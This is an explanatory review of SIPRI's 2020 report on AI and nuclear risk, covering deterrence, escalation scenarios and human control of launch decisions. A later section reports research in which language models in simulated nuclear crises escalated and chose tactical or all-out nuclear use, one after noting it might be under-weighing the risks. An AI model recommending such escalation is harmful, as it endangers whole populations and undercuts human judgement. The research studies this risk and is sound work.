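# SIPRI's 2020 Recommendations on AI, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk

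## The 2020 report and the ideas it relies on

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, is a policy report on how artificial intelligence (AI) could change relations among nuclear-armed states and how those states could limit the danger. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has studied conflict and arms control since 1966, released it in June 2020. The five authors came from France, the United States, Russia, China and Sweden. Vincent Boulanin, the lead author, worked on autonomous weapons, and Petr Topychkanov worked on nuclear arms control. Lora Saalman and Fei Su contributed knowledge of China and the Koreas. Moa Peldán Carlsson was a research assistant on new military technology.

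The authors wrote with two developments in mind. The arms control treaties that the United States had built up with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, were collapsing. The United States had left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, and New START, which limited both sides' long-range weapons, was due to expire in 2021. Meanwhile, a breakthrough in machine learning during the 2010s had led governments to treat AI as a source of national power. Diplomats were already discussing military AI in talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but those talks dealt with humanitarian harm in armed conflict and didn't cover nuclear strategy. The authors found the small literature on AI and nuclear weapons abstract and too Western. They hypothesized that AI's effects would differ by region, depending on factors such as the size of the arsenals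 and how evenly matched the rivals were.

They made four recommendations to the experts and officials who work on arms control and nuclear risk:

1. Raise awareness, so that governments, companies, academics and civil society share a vocabulary and a realistic sense of the danger.
2. Increase transparency, for example by publishing national strategies for military AI and explaining how AI fits into plans for nuclear forces.
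3. Solve shared problems together, above all the safety and security of AI systems, and look for uses of AI that benefit everyone.
4. Discuss and agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

States could take these steps in sequence or in parallel. The second and fourth headings, transparency and agreed limits, both include measures on human control. Under transparency, the authors suggest that states disclose the limits they place on AI in their nuclear forces, such as human-control measures. Under agreed limits, the authors raise the possibility of ruling out fully automated nuclear command and control, and they want trained people to verify what warning and intelligence systems report.

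### Deterrence and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. During the cold war the United States and the Soviet Union each kept forces that could survive a first strike and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker, which made attacking irrational. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. The two states protected theirs by dividing their weapons among bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, by hardening missile silos and by making launchers mobile. A technology that helps an enemy find submarines or mobile launchers weakens a second-strike capability, even if the technology is not itself nuclear.

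Retaliation also depends on information about an attack and on launch orders. Early-warning satellites, radars and software detect possible missile attacks. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and give launch orders. When communications links are included, it is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Leaders may have only minutes to identify a threat and choose a response.

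That pressure led both superpowers to adopt launch on warning, a posture that allows retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. It lets a country use missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it relies on the warning being correct. On 3 June 1980, American computers showed a Soviet strike under way, and the number of incoming missiles displayed kept changing. Missile and bomber crews went on alert while officers conferred. The raw sensor data showed no attack, and investigators later traced the alarm to a single failed computer chip.

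The 2020 report judges AI by its effect on strategic stability in the narrowest sense, in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). Under these conditions, states are confident that no adversary could undermine their deterrent by nuclear or other means. The report sets aside broader definitions, which require that nuclear-armed states not fight each other at all, or even that relations among states be generally peaceful.

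Under the narrow definition of strategic stability, two nuclear-armed states could fight a border war and still count as stable, provided that neither saw anything to gain from using nuclear weapons first. Under a broader definition, the war itself would be a failure of stability. The narrow definition provides a usable test for a new technology, which is whether it gives some state a reason to fear for its ability to retaliate. Even under the narrow definition, AI did not arrive in a stable world. China, India and Pakistan were all enlarging their nuclear arsenals in 2020, so arms race stability was already partly missing.

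### What counts as AI and as a nuclear weapon system

SIPRI's 2020 report uses AI as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human thought. It covers only narrow AI, meaning systems that perform particular tasks such as recognising objects in images or translating text. It leaves out artificial general intelligence, a system that would match or exceed human understanding across the board, because it considers this science fiction for the foreseeable future. It describes narrow systems as brittle and reliable only for the tasks and surroundings their engineers intended. Part of that description no longer fits more recent general-purpose models, which handle language, images and computer code in one system.

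The report concentrates on two areas of AI, machine learning and autonomy. A machine learning program finds statistical relationships in large sets of examples instead of following rules written out by engineers. This makes it good at recognising patterns, such as a vehicle in a satellite photograph or an odd signal in radar data, but it also makes its behaviour hard to predict. Engineers can observe the inputs and outputs but have trouble following the computation in between, so they cannot be sure how the system will react to data unlike its training examples.

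Autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out a task without human input, as its program interacts with its surroundings. It does not require machine learning. Intercontinental missiles could steer themselves to their targets decades before the recent advances in machine learning. Boulanin and colleagues therefore place today's AI in a history of automation that goes back to the warning and command systems of the 1960s. The drawback is that "AI" in their survey can mean anything from hand-written rules to a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain that learns from data.

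"Nuclear weapon systems" is an equally broad term. It covers warheads and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that deliver them, as well as command and control, early warning, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about other forces. The report also includes non-nuclear weapons with strategic effects, including long-range precision missiles, armed drones and missile defences. Software that sorts surveillance images therefore falls within the report's scope even if it has no connection to a launch order. This breadth makes sense for a study of second-strike capability, because a drone that could track submarines might alarm a rival more than a new warhead would. However, it also brings in many systems that have little connection to nuclear forces.

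### Workshops, essays and a survey of eight states

The report was the last product of a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. SIPRI held regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo, Sri Lanka, in February 2019, as well as a transregional workshop in New York. The workshops brought AI specialists together with scholars and practitioners of arms control, nuclear strategy and regional security. The project also produced three volumes of expert essays, on the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia. Boulanin (2019) edited the first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, whose 14 contributors mostly expanded talks they had given in Stockholm. The essays express their writers' views, not SIPRI's. Participants and essayists came from 19 countries and territories,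 including all eight states surveyed in the report except North Korea.

The survey covers the eight states that openly declare their nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea. It leaves out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them. For each state, it examines what leaders wanted from military AI, how well placed the state was to develop or acquire the technology, and what its armed forces already used. It draws on open sources, including strategy papers, speeches, budgets, press reports and statements in the talks on autonomous weapons. For China, it also uses research into 400 Chinese-language technical articles, papers and books. For North Korea, whose military doctrines are secret, it uses state media and university journals.

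The report's main conclusion is that all eight states had made AI a priority but had published little about its use in nuclear forces. The evidence that they published little is strong. The United States expected to spend about $494 billion on its nuclear arsenal between 2019 and 2028, yet its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, mentioned autonomy only in a brief reference to a Russian underwater drone. British sources gave no official information on AI's role in the country's nuclear modernisation. French documents did not explicitly connect AI with nuclear weapons. A ten-point plan presented at a Russian defence ministry conference in March 2018 did not explain how Russia would use AI in military missions.

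The claim about priorities is stronger than the country chapters support. It is stronger still in SIPRI's launch statement, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, where the priority is specifically military AI. According to the chapter on Britain, AI was not yet a top or central priority in the country's military modernisation. Pakistan's main AI initiative came from a president without executive power, its armed forces had issued no plan, and state investment in 2018 was 367 million rupees, or about $3.3 million. For North Korea, the authors could not establish whether an AI policy existed.

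The chapters better support a rough ranking of states by their published ambitions. The United States had the most detailed plans, and China and Russia seemed to take it as their benchmark. France and the United Kingdom had only begun to set out what they wanted from military AI, India and Pakistan were less far along, and North Korea's intentions were largely guesswork. The authors preferred to call this competition a "capability race" rather than an arms race because states were competing for engineers, data and computing power, much of which belonged to civilian companies, and were not yet trying to amass AI weapons.

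A table for each country also lists AI systems relevant to nuclear deterrence. The American and North Korean tables differ most.

| Area | United States | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning and ISR | Project Maven, which analyses surveillance video; a swarm of up to 100 small drones; an unmanned aircraft and an underwater drone | Research on detecting network intrusions and on mobile robots |
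| Command and control | Reported use in managing the nuclear stockpile; Deep Green, a planning aid for commanders | A unit under an intelligence agency, with no details of its AI work |
| Strike, delivery and missile defence | Three hypersonic weapons, with AI use unclear; the Aegis missile defence system | No examples found |
| Other | A contest in automatic repair of software flaws; autonomous vessels | Signs of possible work on AI for cyber operations |

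The American table has 13 entries. Boulanin and colleagues classed 11 as research and development, one as in production and one, Aegis, as deployed. Only the entry on stockpile management concerns nuclear weapons directly, and they could say nothing about what the AI did in that case. Project Maven processed footage from counterinsurgency operations.

North Korea's entries all describe research and are based largely on academic papers and reports about those papers. The authors acknowledge in the text that they found no public evidence of machine learning or autonomy in the country's nuclear forces, although the table's title refers to the adoption of AI in its "nuclear deterrence architecture". The tables are best read as showing which states were working on technology that could one day be used in their nuclear forces.

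### What this evidence can show about secret systems

Open sources are good evidence of declared priorities, public budgets and announced tests, but much weaker evidence about secret systems, as the authors acknowledge. States may exaggerate some advances and play down others. In August 2018 a Russian general announced that an upgraded strategic bomber, the Tu-22M3M, "has artificial intelligence", but the authors could not confirm whether it did, or for what purpose. A blank in one of their tables means only that they found no information.

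Differences in openness also skew the comparison between countries. The United States probably did lead in military AI in 2020, given its decades of research spending, but it also published the most, and a survey of public documents cannot fully separate how advanced a country is from how much it publishes. Where official sources ran out, the report often relied on inference. For instance, it judged that AI was likely to play some part in British and Chinese nuclear modernisation because both countries were using or developing it elsewhere in their armed forces. That is a reasonable guess about where the two countries were heading, but it is not evidence of any particular system.

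Outside observers would struggle to assess military AI even with better access. Unlike a missile silo, which a satellite can photograph, AI is software, and Boulanin pointed out in the 2019 volume that this makes a tangible evaluation of military capabilities difficult. When the 2020 report came out, he told SIPRI that nuclear-armed states had "not been transparent" about the role of AI in their nuclear forces, and that any account of when and how they would adopt it could only be speculative.

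Workshops do little to fill this gap, since a participant who knows about classified systems could hardly describe them to foreign colleagues. Workshops and published expert writing are more useful for learning what people in one country fear from another. These fears matter because a state may change its forces or doctrine in response to a capability it wrongly believes its rival has. Some Pakistani experts worried that AI would improve India's early warning and space-based surveillance, and so threaten the survival of Pakistan's deterrent. Officially, India had no satellites commissioned for nuclear-related surveillance or early warning.

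## How AI could make nuclear war more or less likely

In the fourth chapter of the 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues examine how AI could change the chance of nuclear war. Fear of a rival's technology, whether or not it is justified, is central to the chapter. Their reasoning starts from second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI that strengthens a state's trust in this ability makes nuclear war less likely, and AI that weakens that trust makes it more likely. A single system can do both, because whatever makes its owner feel safer may make a rival feel exposed, a problem that scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.

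### Uses that could steady relations

Leaders who have only minutes to judge an alarm would benefit from software that sorts sensor data faster and makes fewer mistakes. The United States already uses semi-automated systems to detect and track possible missile launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. Shortly before the SIPRI report, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) similarly argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation, properly used, could give leaders more time in a crisis and help transmit launch orders faithfully.

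AI could also protect nuclear forces from cyberattack and predict which parts of a system are about to fail. With AI, officials could rehearse crises in more realistic wargames. The University of California, Berkeley, had developed an online game called SIGNAL to study how players behave in an escalating conflict when they have, for example, precise, low-yield nuclear weapons.

AI could also help arms control inspectors. Image-recognition software can search satellite photographs for signs of nuclear activity, a job that once only technologically advanced states could do. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests was working on machine learning for its own network. But nobody had settled what counted as good training data, and a state under inspection could try to fool the software with false data. There was also no reliable mathematical method for checking a deep neural network.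 If such a system's results led to an accusation of cheating, the accused government could reject them.

Boulanin and colleagues also list new delivery systems, such as hypersonic weapons and unmanned submarines, among the stabilizing uses, since these could be harder for an enemy to destroy. Later in the chapter, they describe the same weapons as threats. Their effect depends on who has them. A weaker state could use AI to make its deterrent more secure and so restore mutual vulnerability, while a dominant state could use it to widen its lead. The authors therefore expect different results in different regions and do not try to calculate a net effect.

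### Tracking submarines

Submarines armed with ballistic missiles are the hardest nuclear launchers to find because they can patrol most of the world's oceans and underwater sensors have a short range. An attacker that cannot find them cannot destroy them in a first strike or tell where retaliation would come from. Some analysts therefore credit these submarines with steadying relations between the United States and the Soviet Union during the cold war.

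Some fear that autonomous vessels will end submarines' concealment. Surface and underwater drones could be cheap enough for a navy to deploy in very large numbers. They could stay at sea for long periods without a crew or a constant radio link, and machine learning could help them pick out a submarine's signature from background noise. If enough of them covered enough of the ocean, they could detect, follow and perhaps attack submarines. A state that relied on submarines for retaliation would then have to consider using its weapons early in a crisis, before it lost them.

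Naval warfare experts regarded this scenario with "extreme scepticism" for two reasons. Seawater weakens and distorts the signals that reveal a submarine, and better software cannot recover a signal that never reaches the sensor. Engineers would also have to make sensors work well on small drones and get the drones to the right places. Horowitz and colleagues add that an attacker must track a submarine or mobile missile long enough for a weapon to reach it, and a disarming strike would require doing this for many targets at once.

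These objections apply mainly to the open ocean. A submarine may have to pass through a strait or another narrow passage to reach its patrol area, and far fewer drones would be needed to watch for it there. The drones could alert other forces and act as a virtual barrier. Boulanin and colleagues thought this was a realistic worry for China, France, India and Britain, which have few such submarines and must send them along routes that a rival could easily monitor. Russia and the United States had some reason for concern too, because their fleets had shrunk since the cold war. Chinese experts were particularly interested because China's own submarines were vulnerable and the same sensors could help it find foreign ones.

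Detecting a submarine in a strait gives its position only at that moment. To threaten a state's ability to retaliate, an adversary would have to follow the submarine out to sea, and navies have procedures for shaking off pursuers. Still, if a state has only one or two submarines on patrol, an adversary that tracked one would put at least half of them at risk.

Newer work supports this division between large and small forces. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) judge that technologically advanced states will probably keep the main parts of their second-strike capability in the near term, because even with AI an attacker would need large forces to destroy submarines, missile silos and scattered airbases. They think the smaller and less varied arsenals of states such as India, Pakistan and North Korea may become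 more vulnerable.

### Conventional strikes, missile defence and autonomous delivery

AI could also help non-nuclear weapons threaten nuclear forces. Better guidance could help conventional missiles get past air defences, and conventionally armed stealth drones or hypersonic vehicles could attack nuclear sites. Cyberattacks could disable command systems before a launch. The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, because a state may interpret a strike on its conventional forces as an attempt to disable its nuclear forces.

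If AI helps one side's missile defences detect and intercept more missiles, the other side may doubt that its retaliation would get through. According to Boulanin and colleagues, China and Russia were thought to be pursuing underwater drones and hypersonic vehicles partly in response to American missile defence.

Some of these drones could carry nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed drone on a long patrol might survive a first strike, but its operators could lose control of it through a malfunction or a hack. American commanders had repeatedly rejected nuclear-armed drones. Russia was developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-armed underwater drone. The authors suggested that Russia's interest might stem from its relative weakness in conventional weapons and missile defence.

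### Harm from AI that does not yet work

Boulanin and colleagues called these scenarios speculative. They expected the latest advances in machine learning and autonomy to take "many years, if not decades" to become military capabilities. Yet they thought the harm could come much sooner, because a state responds to what it believes about its rivals, and AI is easy to misjudge from outside. A government that concludes that its second-strike capability is in danger might react in five ways:

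1. Join a race for military AI and, for fear of falling behind, field systems before engineers have tested them properly.
2. Build more or newer nuclear weapons. Russian analysts openly discussed this after the United States published a plan in 2014 to preserve its military lead through new technology. One study claimed that Russia would copy American strategy of the 1950s, which relied on tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, to make up for larger Soviet conventional forces.
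3. Drop a restraint in its nuclear doctrine. Workshop participants discussed whether China or India might give up its no-first-use policy.
4. Keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. In 2020 only Russia and the United States had deployed weapons that they could launch within minutes.
5. Automate retaliation, following the example of the Soviet system Perimetr.

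The authors thought some of these were more likely than others. Some workshop participants thought fear of AI would lead a state to raise its alert level only if relations were already collapsing. The authors considered full automation unlikely for any major nuclear power, although they could imagine it tempting North Korea, and no formal agreement ruled it out. Horowitz and colleagues similarly thought that the more a state fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive autonomous systems may look, even if they are unreliable.

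This argument about perception is plausible but difficult to test, because AI is usually accompanied by other reasons for fear. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China's nuclear build-up is probably partly a response to concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. Those weapons would worry Chinese planners even without AI, so although the build-up is consistent with the argument, it does not show how much of the fear comes from AI.

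### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

The second half of the chapter moves from the general balance between states to specific ways a crisis could turn nuclear. Escalation is accidental when it results from something nobody planned, such as a malfunction. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not expect its rival to see the act as crossing a threshold. It is deliberate when a state crosses a threshold intentionally.

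Workshop participants returned to a famous false alarm when discussing accidental escalation. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko showed five missiles approaching from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supervising the system, checked other information with his team, but they could not be certain whether the attack was real. Petrov still reported, correctly, that it was a false alarm, because he knew the system had flaws and it made no sense to him that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

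In the modern version, a warning system based on machine learning makes the same mistake and commanders again have minutes to respond. Participants disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected automation bias to make matters worse, because operators would see less need to check a system that usually performed better than the old one. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert had learned to cope with them. Such states, the expert said, would compare several systems, each with its own algorithm and training data, rather than launch on a warning from one.

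Others answered that an insecure state, often naming North Korea, might lack the money or the will for such precautions. Yet North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems or operationally deployed nuclear weapons at the time, so a false alarm there seemed unlikely to lead to a launch except in a deep crisis. Another objection, which also applied to the major powers, was that as warning systems become more complex, officers may be unable to tell whether an alarm reflects a real attack, a fault or enemy interference.

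The Russian expert's answer is convincing for a fault like the failed chip of 1980, which affected one part of one system, but less so for machine learning. Separate systems protect against error only if they fail for different reasons. Because no state has real data on a large missile attack, engineers in different teams may rely on similar simulations and build in the same blind spot.

A participant's scenario near Murmansk, home to a major Russian naval base, illustrates inadvertent escalation. Russian underwater sensors detect an object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. The poor visibility that protects submarines also makes the object difficult to identify. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, and the United States sees the change and does the same. The object is a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear American ally, which has lost control of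 it and has not told Washington. Although the drone arrived by accident, both countries raised their alert levels deliberately, and each sees the other's precaution as a threat.

Most participants did not think a misidentified drone would be enough to cause nuclear war, at least in the near term. After a suicide attack killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in February 2019, India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons. China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it about a week later, and relations did not suffer much. Seizing a crewed submarine would have been far more serious. An American participant concluded that drones would increase the number of minor confrontations more than the risk of escalation. The danger seemed greater between Russia and the United States, whose relations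 were poor and whose weapons were on alert.

Workshop participants considered a scenario of deliberate escalation in which a state has fallen so far behind in conventional weapons that it can seriously damage its enemy only with nuclear ones. AI might have contributed to the gap by improving the enemy's missiles, air defences and cyber defences. Participants found this believable for a country such as North Korea. They were more sceptical of a second scenario, in which a state launches a preventive strike because an AI system predicts an attack. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers would have to train the system on wargames, which would contain assumptions about the enemy. Leaders would probably look for other evidence before acting.

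Even in the case of the weaker state, AI is only one cause of the imbalance, and the two sides are already in a grave crisis or at war. Boulanin and colleagues therefore concluded that AI alone was unlikely to trigger the use of nuclear weapons. They gave at least as much weight to political tension, poor communication and badly signalled intentions. Their conclusion is sound but modest, because hardly any technology could start a nuclear war by itself, and states have gone through many crises without nuclear war. The workshops could not measure how much AI would add to the danger once a crisis had begun, which is the harder problem.

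### Deepfakes

The authors also considered how a third party could use fakes to provoke a crisis between nuclear-armed states. It could release fake videos of American soldiers killed by chemical weapons in Syria, or a fake recording suggesting that the United States had put its nuclear forces on high alert. Other states might then raise their own alert levels. The authors expected intelligence agencies to expose such fakes eventually, but tension could rise sharply in the meantime. Indian and Pakistani participants worried that some states would be less prepared than others, and that one government believing a fake would be enough to cause a crisis.

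In 2020 the main obstacle seemed to be skill. A forger needed technical expertise and suitable data to make a convincing fake, and a communication campaign to spread it. The requirement for expertise and data is now out of date. Consumer software can produce realistic video from a written description and copy a voice from a short recording, so many more groups could attempt such a deception. A government that has its own satellites and intelligence sources is still much harder to deceive than the public. A fake would do the most harm if it spread during a real crisis, when officials had little time to check it.

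### How the 2020 forecasts have held up

The latest AI reached the armed forces sooner than the forecast of many years or decades. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite several cases in which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar. Within five years of the SIPRI report, a state without nuclear weapons was using AI against parts of a nuclear deterrent. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 put more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including drones, as a possible reason for nuclear use. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, which supports the authors' view that such attacks need not cause escalation on their own.

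Change has been slower inside nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Defense Department, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Work on nuclear systems has continued, including on NC3 cybersecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns more urgently that integration is under way without adequate safeguards. The two accounts are compatible, because even low-priority work at the Pentagon can bring real changes to nuclear systems. Boulanin and colleagues separately predicted "slow and steady" adoption in nuclear weapon systems, and that forecast has been more accurate.

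The recommendations' focus on narrow AI has aged less well. SIPRI did foresee more capable decision-support systems, but a single language model can now summarise intelligence, compare options and recommend one in fluent prose, so it can influence a decision without being connected to a weapon. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that even the wording or layout of a model's answer may push an officer towards escalation, and that a system so easy to talk to may seem more capable than it is.

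*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are entering defence and national-security work. Researchers now test how these models behave in nuclear crises. In an early study by Rivera and colleagues, models played the leaders of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear options.

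In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three AI models against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated crises between two nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also programmed occasional accidents, which replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

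| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use | Games reaching threats of strategic nuclear attack | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a programmed accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure. The result is still troubling because leaders may have to make nuclear decisions in minutes.

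Jensen and colleagues used a different method and found that models chose nuclear options much less often than in Payne's study. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of answers. Each answer was a single recommendation from a fixed list, whereas Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could lose. The difference in results suggests that a model's caution in a short test does not reliably predict its behaviour in a long crisis.

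Neither experiment included officers who could question or ignore the advice, and developers have since released newer models. But the experiments reveal weaknesses that are absent from the 2020 account of brittle, single-purpose software. Chernavskikh and Palayer contrast Petrov with AI that cannot exercise doubt. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then escalated sharply in the same turn. Jensen and colleagues found that five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, so an officer who asked once could get firm advice that the model would have changed if asked again.

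## Human control over nuclear launch decisions

To keep AI from starting a nuclear war by mistake, Boulanin and colleagues rely above all on people. The false alarms of the cold war persuaded them that human judgement, such as Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, should remain the last check on a machine. Their main requirements for nuclear-armed states are:

1. Only people authorise a nuclear launch.
2. Early-warning systems stay separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the link between them.
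3. Trained analysts check what warning and ISR systems report.
4. No launch decision rests on a single source of information.
5. Machine learning stays out of the most critical systems, above all command and control, until engineers can test it reliably.

A state could adopt all of these measures without waiting for a treaty. Separating warning systems from launch systems prevents a false alarm from directly triggering a launch. One workshop expert also wanted to separate the staff, so that the officers who run warning systems never authorise a launch.

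The rule on machine learning is conditional. In 2020 engineers had no reliable way to verify that a machine learning system was safe. Boulanin and colleagues also thought command and control had little need for machine learning, since ordinary rule-based software could automate the process further. They thought AI could be useful for peripheral tasks, such as detecting cyberattacks or flying drones that could relay messages if satellites failed. They urged states to fund research on testing and explaining machine learning, and to bring together the engineers who design these systems and the officers who use them.

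The edge of command and control is hard to locate, however, now that language models can advise commanders.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

A person is "in the loop" when a machine cannot complete an action without that person's approval. Approval is a weak safeguard if the person trusts the machine too much, trusts it too little or has lost track of what it is doing. Boulanin and colleagues discuss all three failures, and there are examples of the last two in military history.

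Automation bias is too much trust in a machine. A later SIPRI study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), describes how it can develop slowly, as officers come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement. A person would still approve every step, so the procedure would look sound from outside.

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Boulanin and colleagues use the case to illustrate under-trust, in which operators disregard correct information from a machine. Petrov, by contrast, doubted a system that was wrong. Telling officers to be more sceptical of machines would therefore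 prevent some disasters but make others, like the Vincennes shootdown, more likely.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, although the battery crews had the authority to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues attribute these incidents to the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which an operator who has mostly been watching an automated system must suddenly take over in an emergency and cannot understand the situation in time.

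The 2020 report recommends that engineers test a new system's limits as well as its abilities, and run trials to measure how well operators understand what is happening. It also calls for thorough operator training, which automation often makes more necessary because a supervisor has to know when the machine is likely to fail. Finally, it recommends that commanders spread decisions along the chain of command so that one person's mistake is not enough to cause a launch.

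None of this gives leaders more time to decide. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues recount that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can consult analysts and compare sensors in that time. A government could wait for the missile to land if it was confident that its forces would survive, but not if it planned to launch on warning. How much control people have therefore depends on nuclear posture as well as software.

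### Why warning channels need to differ

Boulanin and colleagues want warning systems to combine different types of sensor and different pattern-recognition algorithms to avoid shared blind spots. They also want engineers to use different data to train algorithms that do the same job.

An illustration with invented figures shows why. Suppose a state has two warning channels, one using satellites and one using radar, and each gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is

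1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

or about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that a tenth of the satellite channel's errors also affect the radar channel, perhaps because engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks. The chance of a shared false alarm is then about

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

or once in 27 years. Double false alarms have become about 100 times more common, although each channel on its own is exactly as reliable as before. Engineers who tested the channels separately would not notice the difference. A third channel with the same flaw would not help either, because whatever fooled the first two would fool it as well.

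Requiring both channels to agree also makes a state more likely to miss a real attack. If each channel independently misses 1 real attack in 100, a state that waits for both will miss almost 2 in 100. Su and colleagues warn that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may push states towards wider and quicker use of AI. The same fear could tempt governments to act on either alarm instead of waiting for both, especially in the insecure states that most need the safeguard. If errors are independent, a government that acts on either alarm would face a false alarm on about 2 days in 1,000, which is twice the rate of a single channel and about 2,000 times the rate if it waited for both.

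### Perimetr and the proposed ban

Cold war planners considered taking people out of command and control in only two situations. One was missile defence, where an interceptor might have to fire before anyone could react. The other was a strike that killed the national leadership and left nobody to order retaliation. For the second case the Soviet Union deployed Perimetr in 1985, a system better known in the West as the Dead Hand. As Boulanin and colleagues set it out, its logic was:

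- IF the system was active,
- AND IF it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory,
- AND IF it could not reach the General Staff's war room,
- THEN it would set retaliation in motion.

Perimetr used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. If the link to the war room still worked, the system did nothing, on the assumption that the leaders were alive. If the link was dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Perimetr was only semi-automated because people kept the final decision.

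Perimetr was reportedly meant to calm Soviet leaders as well as threaten adversaries, since a leader who knew that retaliation was certain would have less reason to launch early on an uncertain warning. The United States built rockets that could broadcast launch orders if normal communications failed, but it did not build an equivalent of Perimetr, for fear that a malfunction could cause a catastrophe. Russian reports describe upgrades to Perimetr, but Boulanin and colleagues could not tell whether these involved AI.

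Full automation of nuclear command and control was the only use of AI that troubled every participant in SIPRI's workshops. They thought it morally wrong and likely to increase the risk of accidental or inadvertent nuclear war. Boulanin and colleagues therefore suggested that states might agree to prohibit it under international law. Such a ban would set a clear limit and leave states free to use AI for other military purposes.

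A ban this narrow would probably have permitted Perimetr, because the officers in the bunker made the final decision, even though a machine determined when they received the power to make it. The officers would also have been cut off from their leaders and had little means of checking what had happened. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that states could instead accept a positive duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the launch decision. This duty could cover a system such as Perimetr, but only if the parties agreed on what "meaningful" required.

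Either version would be hard to verify. To confirm that a command system has no automatic mode, inspectors would have to read its code, and a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to let them. Even a full inspection would give only brief assurance, since programmers could change the software the next day. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a ban might have no verification protocol, like the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972. That precedent is discouraging because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme.

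### The argument for automatic retaliation

Some strategists think automation would make deterrence stronger. In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, which called for an automated response system using AI. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. In their view, a system with responses chosen in advance could act in time, so an enemy could not expect to escape retaliation by striking quickly.

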